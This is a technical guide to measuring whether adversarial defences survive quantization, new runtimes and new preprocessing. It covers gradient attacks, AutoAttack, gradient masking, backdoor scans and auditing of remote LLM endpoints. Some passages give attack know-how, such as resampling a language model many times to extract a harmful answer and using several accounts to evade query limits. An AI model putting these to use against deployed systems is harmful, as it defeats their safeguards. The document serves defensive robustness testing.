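# Testing whether adversarial defences survive quantization, new hardware and new data

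## What a robustness figure measures, and what changes on deployment

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In image classification, where much of the early research was done, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. A defence is a change to the model, its training or the system around it that makes such inputs rarer or harder to find. Researchers usually publish a defence with a robustness figure measured on one model in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, on one kind of processor and with one dataset. The deployed system may differ in all of these. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) describes this mismatch for scans that look for hidden behaviour planted in a model: nearly all published evaluations use full-precision models, while phones, edge devices and low-cost cloud services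 routinely run compressed ones. To find out whether a published figure still holds after such a change, a tester has to know what the figure measures and which parts of the system can change it.

### Threat models and attacks

A robustness figure is meaningful only under a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any misclassification (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most query the model and read its outputs. Capability is usually expressed as a perturbation budget ε. Given a natural input x and a distance measure D, the attacker may submit any x′ with D(x, x′) ≤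 ε. For images, D is commonly the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. A good result at that budget does not guarantee robustness at 16/255, or against an attacker who rotates the picture.

Such small changes can do damage because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a single weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who adds ε wherever the weight is positive, and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, raises the sum by ε·m·n. No input has moved by more than ε, yet the total grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255 the sum moves by about 9.6. Neural networks are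 not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and built from it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, which training minimizes. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and FGSM changes each pixel by the full ε in that direction in one step. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with ε = 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), with an average confidence of 97.6%.

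Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and corrects its course after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD can still fail badly in practice, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of the failures to its fixed step size and the loss function most testers use with it.

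### Defences and the figures they report

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. At each step the developer attacks the current model, then trains it to classify the resulting inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces, and E is the average over the data. A weak inner attack gives a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM inputs and cut its error rate on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM inputs with a large budget had no robustness to PGD. The defence consists entirely of the values of the trained weights, which quantization alters, so a tester has no separate component to inspect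 after deployment.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks assembled by Croce and Hein, counts an input as lost if any of the four succeeds on it. Since a better attack can only lower the figure, a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and how close it comes depends on the attacker's effort. One adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers, robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and for 13 the difference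 exceeded 10 percentage points.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and it needs a stated denominator. For another CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, Croce and Hein report 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The attack made the model misclassify 43.1% of all test inputs that it had otherwise classified correctly, or 49.5% when counted as a share of only the correctly classified inputs. The model's total error under attack was 56.0%. A writer could call any of these three percentages a success rate. For backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, Pandey and Ye instead measure the share of inputs carrying the attacker's trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

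Gradient masking makes a model appear robust because the attack receives useless gradients, even though adversarial inputs still exist. It can happen by accident. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. In finite-precision arithmetic the gradient then becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model in which this happened at almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD effective again. Their own cross-entropy attack, without that rescaling, left the model with 79.67% accuracy, compared with 40.22% under all four of their attacks together.

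Masking has misled experienced researchers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The paper also lists warning signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterated one, or an attack with an unlimited budget that succeeds less than 100% of the time. Testers have since come to treat the list as sufficient for ruling out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not fit every known case. Rounding causes its own form of masking, because the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere.

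### Quantization

Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits, for instance as 8-bit or 4-bit integers (INT8, INT4) in place of 32-bit floating point. It saves memory, time and energy. In the symmetric form that Pandey and Ye use, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = s · clamp(round(w / s), −2ᵇ⁻¹, 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1), with s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

where b is the number of bits. In words: divide by the step s, round to the nearest integer, clamp the integer to the range that b bits can hold, and multiply by s again.

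Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27. At 8 bits the highest integer is 127, so the step s is 0.01. A weight of 0.123 is 12.3 steps, which rounds to 12 steps, or 0.12. At 4 bits the highest integer is 7, so s is about 0.181. The same weight is now 0.68 of a step, which rounds to 1 step, or about 0.181, nearly 50% larger than the original. Every weight with a magnitude below about 0.09 becomes zero. The largest weight sets the step for all the others, so a single outlier of 12.7 would raise the 8-bit step to 0.1 and turn 0.123 into 0.1. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) lists such outliers among the common causes of failure when developers simply round a finished model.

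Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished model without retraining it. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes PTQ as the usual first choice because it is fast and needs no retraining with labelled data, but says it may not suffice at 4 bits and below, particularly when the activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) are also in low precision. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) also reports a significant advantage for QAT at 4 bits. Both findings concern clean accuracy. When the model is a defence, PTQ changes its weights after adversarial training has finished, whereas QAT trains them again, and if this retraining uses only natural inputs, it does not optimize for robustness.

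The same label can also cover two kinds of execution. In simulated quantization, the program rounds values to the low-bit grid but does the arithmetic in floating point, which lets a tester approximate gradients with ordinary tools. Native execution runs the converted model on the actual runtime and device. It may use integer arithmetic throughout, which *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) contrasts with simulation. Conversion may also merge neighbouring layers before rounding, so the weights it rounds differ from those in the training checkpoint. Pandey and Ye use both kinds of execution. Their INT8 models run through PyTorch's quantized routines, with the activation step size set at run time from the observed range, while their INT4 models are simulated. A simulated INT4 result is evidence about the effect of coarse weights, but it does not show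 what a particular 4-bit runtime would do.

### The transfer gap

A deployed model is a function of more than its input. Write its output as F(x; θ, e), where x is the raw input, θ the weights as stored, and e the environment: number format, runtime, compiler, hardware, batching and preprocessing. Even the order in which a processor adds floating-point numbers belongs to e. The reference configuration is the setting in which the defence's published robustness was measured, with weights θ₀, environment e₀ and data P₀. The deployed configuration is everything that fixes the running system's output, with θ₁, e₁ and data P₁, which may differ from P₀ in its cameras, users or subject matter. Let R(θ, e, P) be the robustness under a given threat model; for a classifier, that is the share of inputs from P that F gets right for every perturbation within the budget. Then

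transfer gap = R(θ₀, e₀, P₀) − R(θ₁, e₁, P₁)

A positive gap is a loss of robustness on deployment. For other kinds of defence, R can be a different measure, such as the detection rate of a backdoor scan.

The reference test and the deployed test must use the same threat model, but deployment makes this harder to arrange. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) point out that an attacker on an embedded device may know a model's architecture completely while knowing nothing about its implementation on the chip. If the reference test was fully white-box and the deployed test hides the quantization from the attacker, part of the difference between the two robustness figures comes from the attacker knowing less.

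The attacks must also be strong enough in each configuration. Measured robustness is true robustness plus whatever the attack missed, so the measured drop equals the true drop plus the amount missed in the reference test minus the amount missed in the deployed test. Suppose true robustness is 44% before deployment and 30% after, a drop of 14 percentage points. If a tester measures the 44% correctly but the attack on the deployed model misses 20 points, the tester will measure 50% there and report that quantization improved the defence by 6 points.

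### Why clean accuracy does not settle it

Unchanged clean accuracy after quantization is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is weak evidence of robustness because the two measures depend on the model's behaviour at different points. Let the margin at an input be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model classifies x correctly if the margin at x is positive, but it is robust at x only if the margin is positive even at the point within the budget where it is smallest.

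An image can have a margin of 4.0 while the worst point near it has a margin of only 0.1. If quantization shifts margins by up to 0.3 in either direction, the image keeps a margin of at least 3.7 and is still classified correctly, but the margin at the worst point may fall to −0.2, in which case an attack that used to fail will succeed. The attacker can also search again after quantization and pick the nearby point it has hurt most. Quantization can also make a worst-case margin of −0.1 positive. The transfer gap can therefore have either sign, and its size depends on how many inputs have worst-case margins close to zero, which clean accuracy does not measure.

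Models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robust accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 8/255, one had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy, while another had 89.16% and 0.28%. These are different models rather than two versions of one, so they show only that clean accuracy constrains robustness loosely. A larger clean test set does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one directly.

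### Old inputs, fresh attacks and the defence itself

The easiest way to test a deployed quantized model is to feed it the perturbed images that fooled the reference model. This measures attack transfer, the success on one model of inputs made on another, and a low success rate is weak evidence of safety. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under 7-step PGD, but 86.0% on inputs that the same attack generated using a copy of the network trained only on natural images. A tester with only the second figure would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

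Quantization can produce the same illusion of robustness. Bernhard and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with weights and activations at 2 to 4 bits, and clean accuracy fell only from 89% at full precision to 87 or 88%. Adversarial inputs from several standard attacks transferred poorly between precisions, partly because rounding can map a clean value and its perturbed version to the same level. But when they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label, directly on the quantized models, accuracy fell to between 5% and 9%, compared with 3% at full precision. The average size of the successful changes was also similar, at 0.55 to 0.60 in ℓ2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), compared with 0.58 at full precision.

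None of those classifiers had a defence, so the experiment cannot show whether one would survive quantization. Testing that requires fresh attacks on the defended model before and after quantization, and preferably on an undefended model quantized in the same way. If the defended model's robust accuracy falls from 44% to 35% while the undefended model's stays near zero, the defence has kept most of its benefit, even though fresh attacks now succeed on many more inputs.

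## Recording the system that will run

Measuring a transfer gap means comparing two configurations, so a tester needs a written description of both before running any attack. The defence's paper and code usually describe most of the reference configuration. For the deployed configuration, the tester should read each entry from the running system, because configuration files describe only what someone intended to run. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from SGLang, a popular engine for serving language models. A Llama model that should have had 8-bit weights was running on 16-bit ones, because the engine had loaded the weights without quantizing them. Anyone who attacked that system to test the 8-bit model would have tested the 16-bit model instead.

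### What to write down

| Entry | How it can change a security result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Conversion or a late update changes the function under attack | Hash the converted file that the process has open, and the checkpoint it came from |
| Quantization method and calibration data | They set the step sizes and the range beyond which the runtime clips values | Read steps and ranges from the converted file; hash the calibration set |
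| Layers in higher precision | Two "INT8" models may round different layers | Read the converter's log or a per-layer profile from the device |
| Runtime and compiler | Versions differ in how they merge and compute layers, and in their bugs | Query versions from inside the process |
| Device | Small numerical differences can flip inputs near a decision boundary | Query chip, driver and firmware on the machine |
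| Batch size | It also shifts the numbers slightly, and may vary with other users' traffic | Log the batch size for each test request |
| Preprocessing | It alters the input before the model receives it | Save the tensor or token sequence at the model's input |
| Decoding settings | Random sampling gives repeated attempts more chances | Log them per request, including the server's defaults |
| Surrounding filters | They may block attacks that would have fooled the model | Trace test requests through each filter; note versions and thresholds |

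Calibration data are sample inputs that a developer runs through a model to find the usual range of each activation. The converter chooses step sizes to suit that range, and the runtime clips values outside it. An adversarial input may push activations further than any calibration input did. Clipping can then weaken the attack, but it also makes the gradient zero there, which is a form of gradient masking. A failed gradient attack on a model with narrow ranges is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

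Decoding settings matter because a language model usually picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, while higher temperatures make it pick unlikely tokens more often. If a model answers a harmful request 2% of the time, an attacker who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A tester who asks once at temperature zero may see only a refusal.

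Filters can hide a change in the model behind them. If a filter blocks 90% of attack prompts and the model complies with the rest, the attack success rate over all prompts is 10%. To find out whether quantization has weakened the model's own refusals, the tester also has to run the prompts with the filter off.

### Preprocessing

Before an image reaches a model, software usually decodes the file into pixels, resizes the image and converts the colours. Training and serving code often use different libraries for these steps. Decoders differ because some use a faster, less exact version of the transform that JPEG requires. When resizing, the nearest-neighbour method copies one source pixel for each new pixel, while the bilinear method takes a weighted average of four. Many hardware decoders also produce a compact format that separates brightness from colour, and converting it to red, green and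 blue does not give exactly the same values as direct decoding.

*SysNoise* (2023) measures how much such mismatches harm performance. The experiments trained every image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, using one fixed pipeline, then changed parts of that pipeline at test time. The changes covered four image decoders, 11 resizing methods from two libraries, conversion to another colour format and back, 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and a rounding rule in pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network. For object detectors, the experiments also changed how the models enlarge internal feature maps and calculate the final boxes.

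ResNet-50, a mid-sized classifier with 76.39% accuracy, lost 0.98 percentage points on average when the decoder changed and 0.75 when the resizing method changed (1.69 with the worst method). Changing the pooling rule lowered its accuracy by 1.24 points, INT8 quantization by only 0.06, and all the changes together by 3.95. MCUNet, a network small enough for a microcontroller, lost up to 9.31 points from resizing alone and 9.97 from all the changes combined. Someone who compared a device with the training script could easily blame quantization for a loss that came mostly from image handling. The effects also interact, since adding INT8 after the other changes lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.09 points instead of 0.06.

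The record needs to name the resizing library and its version as well as the method, such as "bilinear". A ResNet-50 trained with the bilinear method of Pillow, a Python imaging library, scored 76.57% when tested with that method, 75.35% with the bilinear method of another library, OpenCV, and 72.09% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. Developers can reduce this sensitivity by choosing the resizing method at random during training. In *SysNoise*, a model trained this way scored between 75.8% and 76.4% across six methods.

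Adversarial training did not reliably help. On most types of mismatch, adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than ordinary ones, particularly when the decoder or resizing method changed. In a separate comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 varied less across resizing methods, but its clean accuracy was 19.2 points lower. These results suggest that a published defence may be sensitive to preprocessing, but they were all measured on unattacked images, so they do not show how its robust accuracy will change.

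Preprocessing also affects the threat model. Published attacks usually change each value of the tensor entering the network by up to ε, whereas someone attacking a deployed system changes a file or a scene before decoding and resizing. Resizing may preserve a change to one source pixel in full (with nearest-neighbour), dilute it (with averaging) or remove it. The record should state where in the pipeline the budget applies. To measure the mismatch between the two pipelines, the tester can pass a few hundred raw images through both, save the tensors and report the mean and largest differences in steps of 1/255, the same unit as the attack budget.

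### Silent errors in the runtime

Serving software can also contain bugs that degrade the output without an error message. Gu and colleagues collected 90 of these silent errors from the public issue trackers of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used engine, and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was an accuracy regression, where the text looked plausible but benchmark scores were worse. The other symptoms were nonsensical output, output that differed between frameworks or settings for the same input, and faults such as malformed JSON or broken tool calls.

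Of the causes, 30.6% were in the serving framework, 25.5% in the implementation of the model (including wrong chat templates, which format a conversation for the model), 24.5% in low-level compute kernels and 19.4% in numerical precision alone. About four-fifths of the causes were therefore something other than floating-point error. The percentages match counts of 30, 25, 24 and 19, which total 98 causes for 70 errors, so some errors probably had more than one cause. In one case, vLLM applied a restricted form of attention to every layer of Gemma 3, a Google model. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, and developers misdiagnosed the problem for months.

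The study did not measure refusals or attacks. Still, a wrong chat template could plausibly weaken refusals too, so a difference between a reference model and a served one may not be due to quantization. Vehicle software has similar problems. In *Scalpel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran generated models in both the training framework and the on-board runtime of Apollo, an autonomous-driving system, and found 16 crashes and 21 cases of invalid or inconsistent numbers. They built those models to expose faults, so the counts give little indication of how often a production model would hit one.

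To separate bugs from ordinary rounding, Gu and colleagues compare the outputs of matching components in the two systems:

error ratio = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε₀)

X_T is the output of the system under test, X_R that of a trusted implementation in the same low precision, Y_R that of the trusted implementation in full precision, and ε₀ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If low precision alone changes the trusted output by 0.020 and the tested system is off by 0.024, the ratio is 1.2. In the reported measurements, 99% of correct components stayed below about 1.4, while faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to over 1,000. For an INT8 deployment, the trusted implementation must simulate INT8 too, or normal quantization error will raise the ratio and be mistaken for a bug.

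### Checking a remote endpoint

When another company runs the model, the tester cannot hash a file or inspect a tensor, and has to infer what is running from its outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several random completions from each, and computes

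MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

where y and y′ are completions from the trusted copy, z and z′ are completions of the same prompt from the endpoint, and k counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If both run the same model, completions match as often across the two sources as within each, and the result is close to zero. Repeated draws from the trusted copy show how large a value chance alone would produce.

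With 25 prompts and about 10 completions per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization or watermarking, though it was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at under a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Only two of the nine providers disclosed optimizations that alter outputs. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Coding and instruction prompts exposed more differences than Wikipedia text, so a security tester should include prompts like those in the planned attack.

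Unofficial resellers may be a greater risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to well-known models. They used a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 endpoints failed. Under one jailbreak, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official service but about 0.67 through the resellers. A tester who used a reseller would have underestimated the danger of the official model.

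A pass on any of these tests is weaker evidence than a failure. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up endpoints with known substitutions, Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of them and the fingerprint test missed 5%. Those substitutions were entirely different models, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which fingerprints failed to detect quantized versions of the correct model. Detection can also depend on model size. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier separated 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with the 8-billion-parameter model.

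An honest provider can fail an identity test. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that these tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest provider's deployment change looks like a substitution. For a security tester, the change matters whatever the motive, because results from the reference model may no longer apply. Providers can also change an endpoint between the identity test and the attack, so it makes sense to repeat the test after the attack. Stronger checks are possible where the provider cooperates. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) audits a small share of requests with verifiable computation, which lets a client check that the provider ran the promised calculation. It reports that this reduces throughput by under 1%.

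A model's outputs can also reveal the hardware and software it runs on. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) ran three small language models on 30 combinations of serving engine, attention code and NVIDIA GPU. Tiny numerical differences occasionally changed the text, which let a classifier identify all three components every time at temperature zero, using as few as 113 prompts. With random sampling, average accuracy fell to 76–80% for the engine and 58–78% for the GPU. The method requires knowing the model and its system prompt, and having reference systems to train the classifier on.

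Output scores carry more information than text. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and attention code with 83.9% accuracy when the language model was known, against 5.6% by chance. When they trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, it identified the number format only 23–60% of the time, against 25% by chance. They could not separate two GPUs with very similar specifications, or different versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software on the same hardware, so a tester cannot complete the whole record by fingerprinting. They also made images that lie on an image classifier's decision boundary and change label with the number format. A tester could keep a few of these images to check that an endpoint that returns only labels is still running the INT8 build.

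### What the attacker can see

An attacker can use the same techniques to learn the configuration, so the record should also state what the deployed system reveals. If it returns only labels, the attacker has to search by trial and error or prepare inputs on another model. Scores are more useful to the attacker because they show whether a small change helped. Estimating the gradient for a 32 × 32 colour image by changing one value at a time takes about 3,073 queries, so a query limit is part of the defence, but Wimbauer and colleagues note that attackers can evade such limits by using several accounts.

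If the full-precision weights are public, an attacker can compute exact gradients on the original model. If the developer also used a standard conversion tool, the attacker can build a close copy of the quantized model. Keeping the calibration data secret is unlikely to help much when similar images are easy to find. An attacker who owns the device can query it without limit and may be able to copy the converted model file from its storage.

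The tester should record both the attacker assumed in the original paper and the attacker the deployed system will face, because the transfer gap requires testing the original and deployed systems under the same threat model. If the deployed system's attacker is weaker, the tester should report any test against it separately.

### A short record

Suppose a warehouse camera stops a conveyor belt when its classifier detects a person. The classifier was adversarially trained, and its published robust accuracy was measured at full precision with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The details below are invented.

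| Entry | Reference | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | FP32 checkpoint, hash 7c1e… | INT8 file, hash b409… |
| Quantization | None | PTQ, calibrated on 500 daytime frames |
| Higher-precision layers | All | First and last, in 16-bit |
| Runtime and device | PyTorch, data-centre GPU | Vendor runtime 3.2, camera chip; compiler version unknown |
| Batch size | 128 | 1 |
| Preprocessing | Pillow decoding, Pillow bilinear | Hardware colour conversion, nearest-neighbour |
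| Difference at model input | – | Mean 2/255; 6% of values above 8/255 |
| Surrounding logic | None | Belt stops if two of three frames show a person |
| Attacker | Knows all weights; changes the tensor | Sees whether the belt stops; original weights are public |

The preprocessing mismatch changes 6% of the input values by more than the attack budget. Perturbations made for the reference pipeline will not reach the network intact, so the tester has to generate new attacks through the camera's own preprocessing. The calibration set contains no night frames, so clipping after dark is a likely source of both errors and gradient masking. The compiler version stays "unknown" in the record until the vendor supplies it. Any result applies only to the file with hash b409…, on that runtime. An attacker who sees only whether the belt stops can still download the original weights and quantize them,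 so a test that relies only on the belt's behaviour would understate the risk.

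## Reproducing the defence's original result

A tester needs a trustworthy figure for the reference configuration before measuring anything on the deployed one. A 2019 paper on a defence called bilateral adversarial training reported 66.9% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it, robust accuracy was 26.93%. Suppose someone now quantizes this classifier, attacks it competently and measures 25%. The transfer gap is about 42 percentage points if they compare with the published figure, but only about 2 if they compare with the AutoAttack result. The other 40 points come from the weak attack in the original evaluation, not from quantization.

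To check the published figure, the tester obtains the trained weights, confirms that they give the published clean accuracy, reruns the developers' own attack, runs a stronger standard attack, and finally writes an adaptive attack for this particular defence. If the developers' attack gives a different figure from the paper's, something is probably wrong with the setup. If it gives the same figure but the standard or adaptive attack gives a much lower one, the original attack was too weak.

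### Matching the published figures

The developers' own checkpoint is the best starting point, because retraining produces a different model. Checkpoints and code have become easier to get. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues found complete source code for only four of the defences they studied. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, obtained code for all thirteen defences they studied, though sometimes only on request. When Croce and Hein could not get a model, they retrained it from the released code, but a few developers could supply neither a model nor code.

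Clean accuracy is a quick check on everything except the attack. If it is several points off the published figure, the likely causes are the wrong checkpoint, the wrong pixel scaling or a different resizing method, and there is no point attacking the model until the problem is fixed. The tester should also match the perturbation budget and the test images, since some papers report robust accuracy on a subset. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier studies that disagreed about whether Transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks. It attributes the disagreement to their different budgets and recommends plotting accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting it at one.

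Rerunning the developers' attack checks that the defence is set up correctly, but it cannot confirm that the defence is robust. Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through this step, so the developers designed their own attack, trained the network against it and reported 80% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reran that attack and also got 80%. They then cut accuracy to 30% with an attack of their own, which showed that the published figure had overstated the defence's robustness by 50 percentage points. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves roughly 50%.

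### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack is the usual choice for the fourth step. Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget so that it can search widely. At fixed points in the run, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The only setting left to choose is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

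The first Auto-PGD run uses cross-entropy loss. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid the vanishing gradients that cross-entropy can produce, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the model's score for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss, but the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries nine wrong classes for each image.

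The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong label. It uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

In these CIFAR-10 results from Croce and Hein, the four attacks fail on different models. Each figure is the model's accuracy (%) after the attack.

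| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Training with an alternative to cross-entropy | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

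FAB did not fool the k-winners-take-all model on any image, leaving its accuracy at the clean value of 79.28%. A tester who had run only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have rated the third model the most robust of the four, although it had no robustness. The label "adversarial training" also does not guarantee a sound figure. On retesting, the original version lost 3 points and the bilateral version lost 40.

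Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 validation images per model. A full run can be slow, and one large CIFAR-10 classifier with 62.8% robust accuracy took 11.8 hours on a single data-centre GPU. Less robust models take less time because AutoAttack drops each image as soon as one attack succeeds.

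### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

A tester may find that someone has already reproduced the defence's result. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, and run AutoAttack on each entry themselves. The threat model is fully white-box, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Developers must publish a paper about the defence and share the checkpoint, at least with the organizers. An entry can appear temporarily without a checkpoint, but it is marked as unverified. If anyone finds an attack that reduces a listed model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower accuracy beside the AutoAttack result.

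RobustBench accepts only models that AutoAttack can test reliably, which rules out those that have zero gradients, contain random components or solve an optimization problem for each input. Rounding during quantization can cause zero gradients, so AutoAttack may be reliable on the reference model but not on its quantized version.

Random components make each gradient noisy. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to such defences by averaging 20 gradient calculations at each step. In all nine cases they tried, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, including one drop from 47.6% to 9.92%. RobustBench still excludes randomized defences, partly because averaging is not always enough and partly because robust accuracy becomes ambiguous when the same image can get different labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested a randomized classifier that misclassified unaltered images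 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by resubmitting the same image.

Defences that optimize at test time typically try to clean the image before classifying it. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Calculating gradients through the whole search is numerically unstable and takes a lot of computation, and PixelDefend's developers dismissed an attack that did so as impractical. They claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran the search as normal but used a simple approximation when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 9%. For both random and optimizing defences, the tester has to go straight from the developers' attack to an adaptive one.

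### Signs that an attack has failed

High robust accuracy can mean a good defence or a bad attack. Some results are possible only if the attack is bad, so a tester should look for them after every run.

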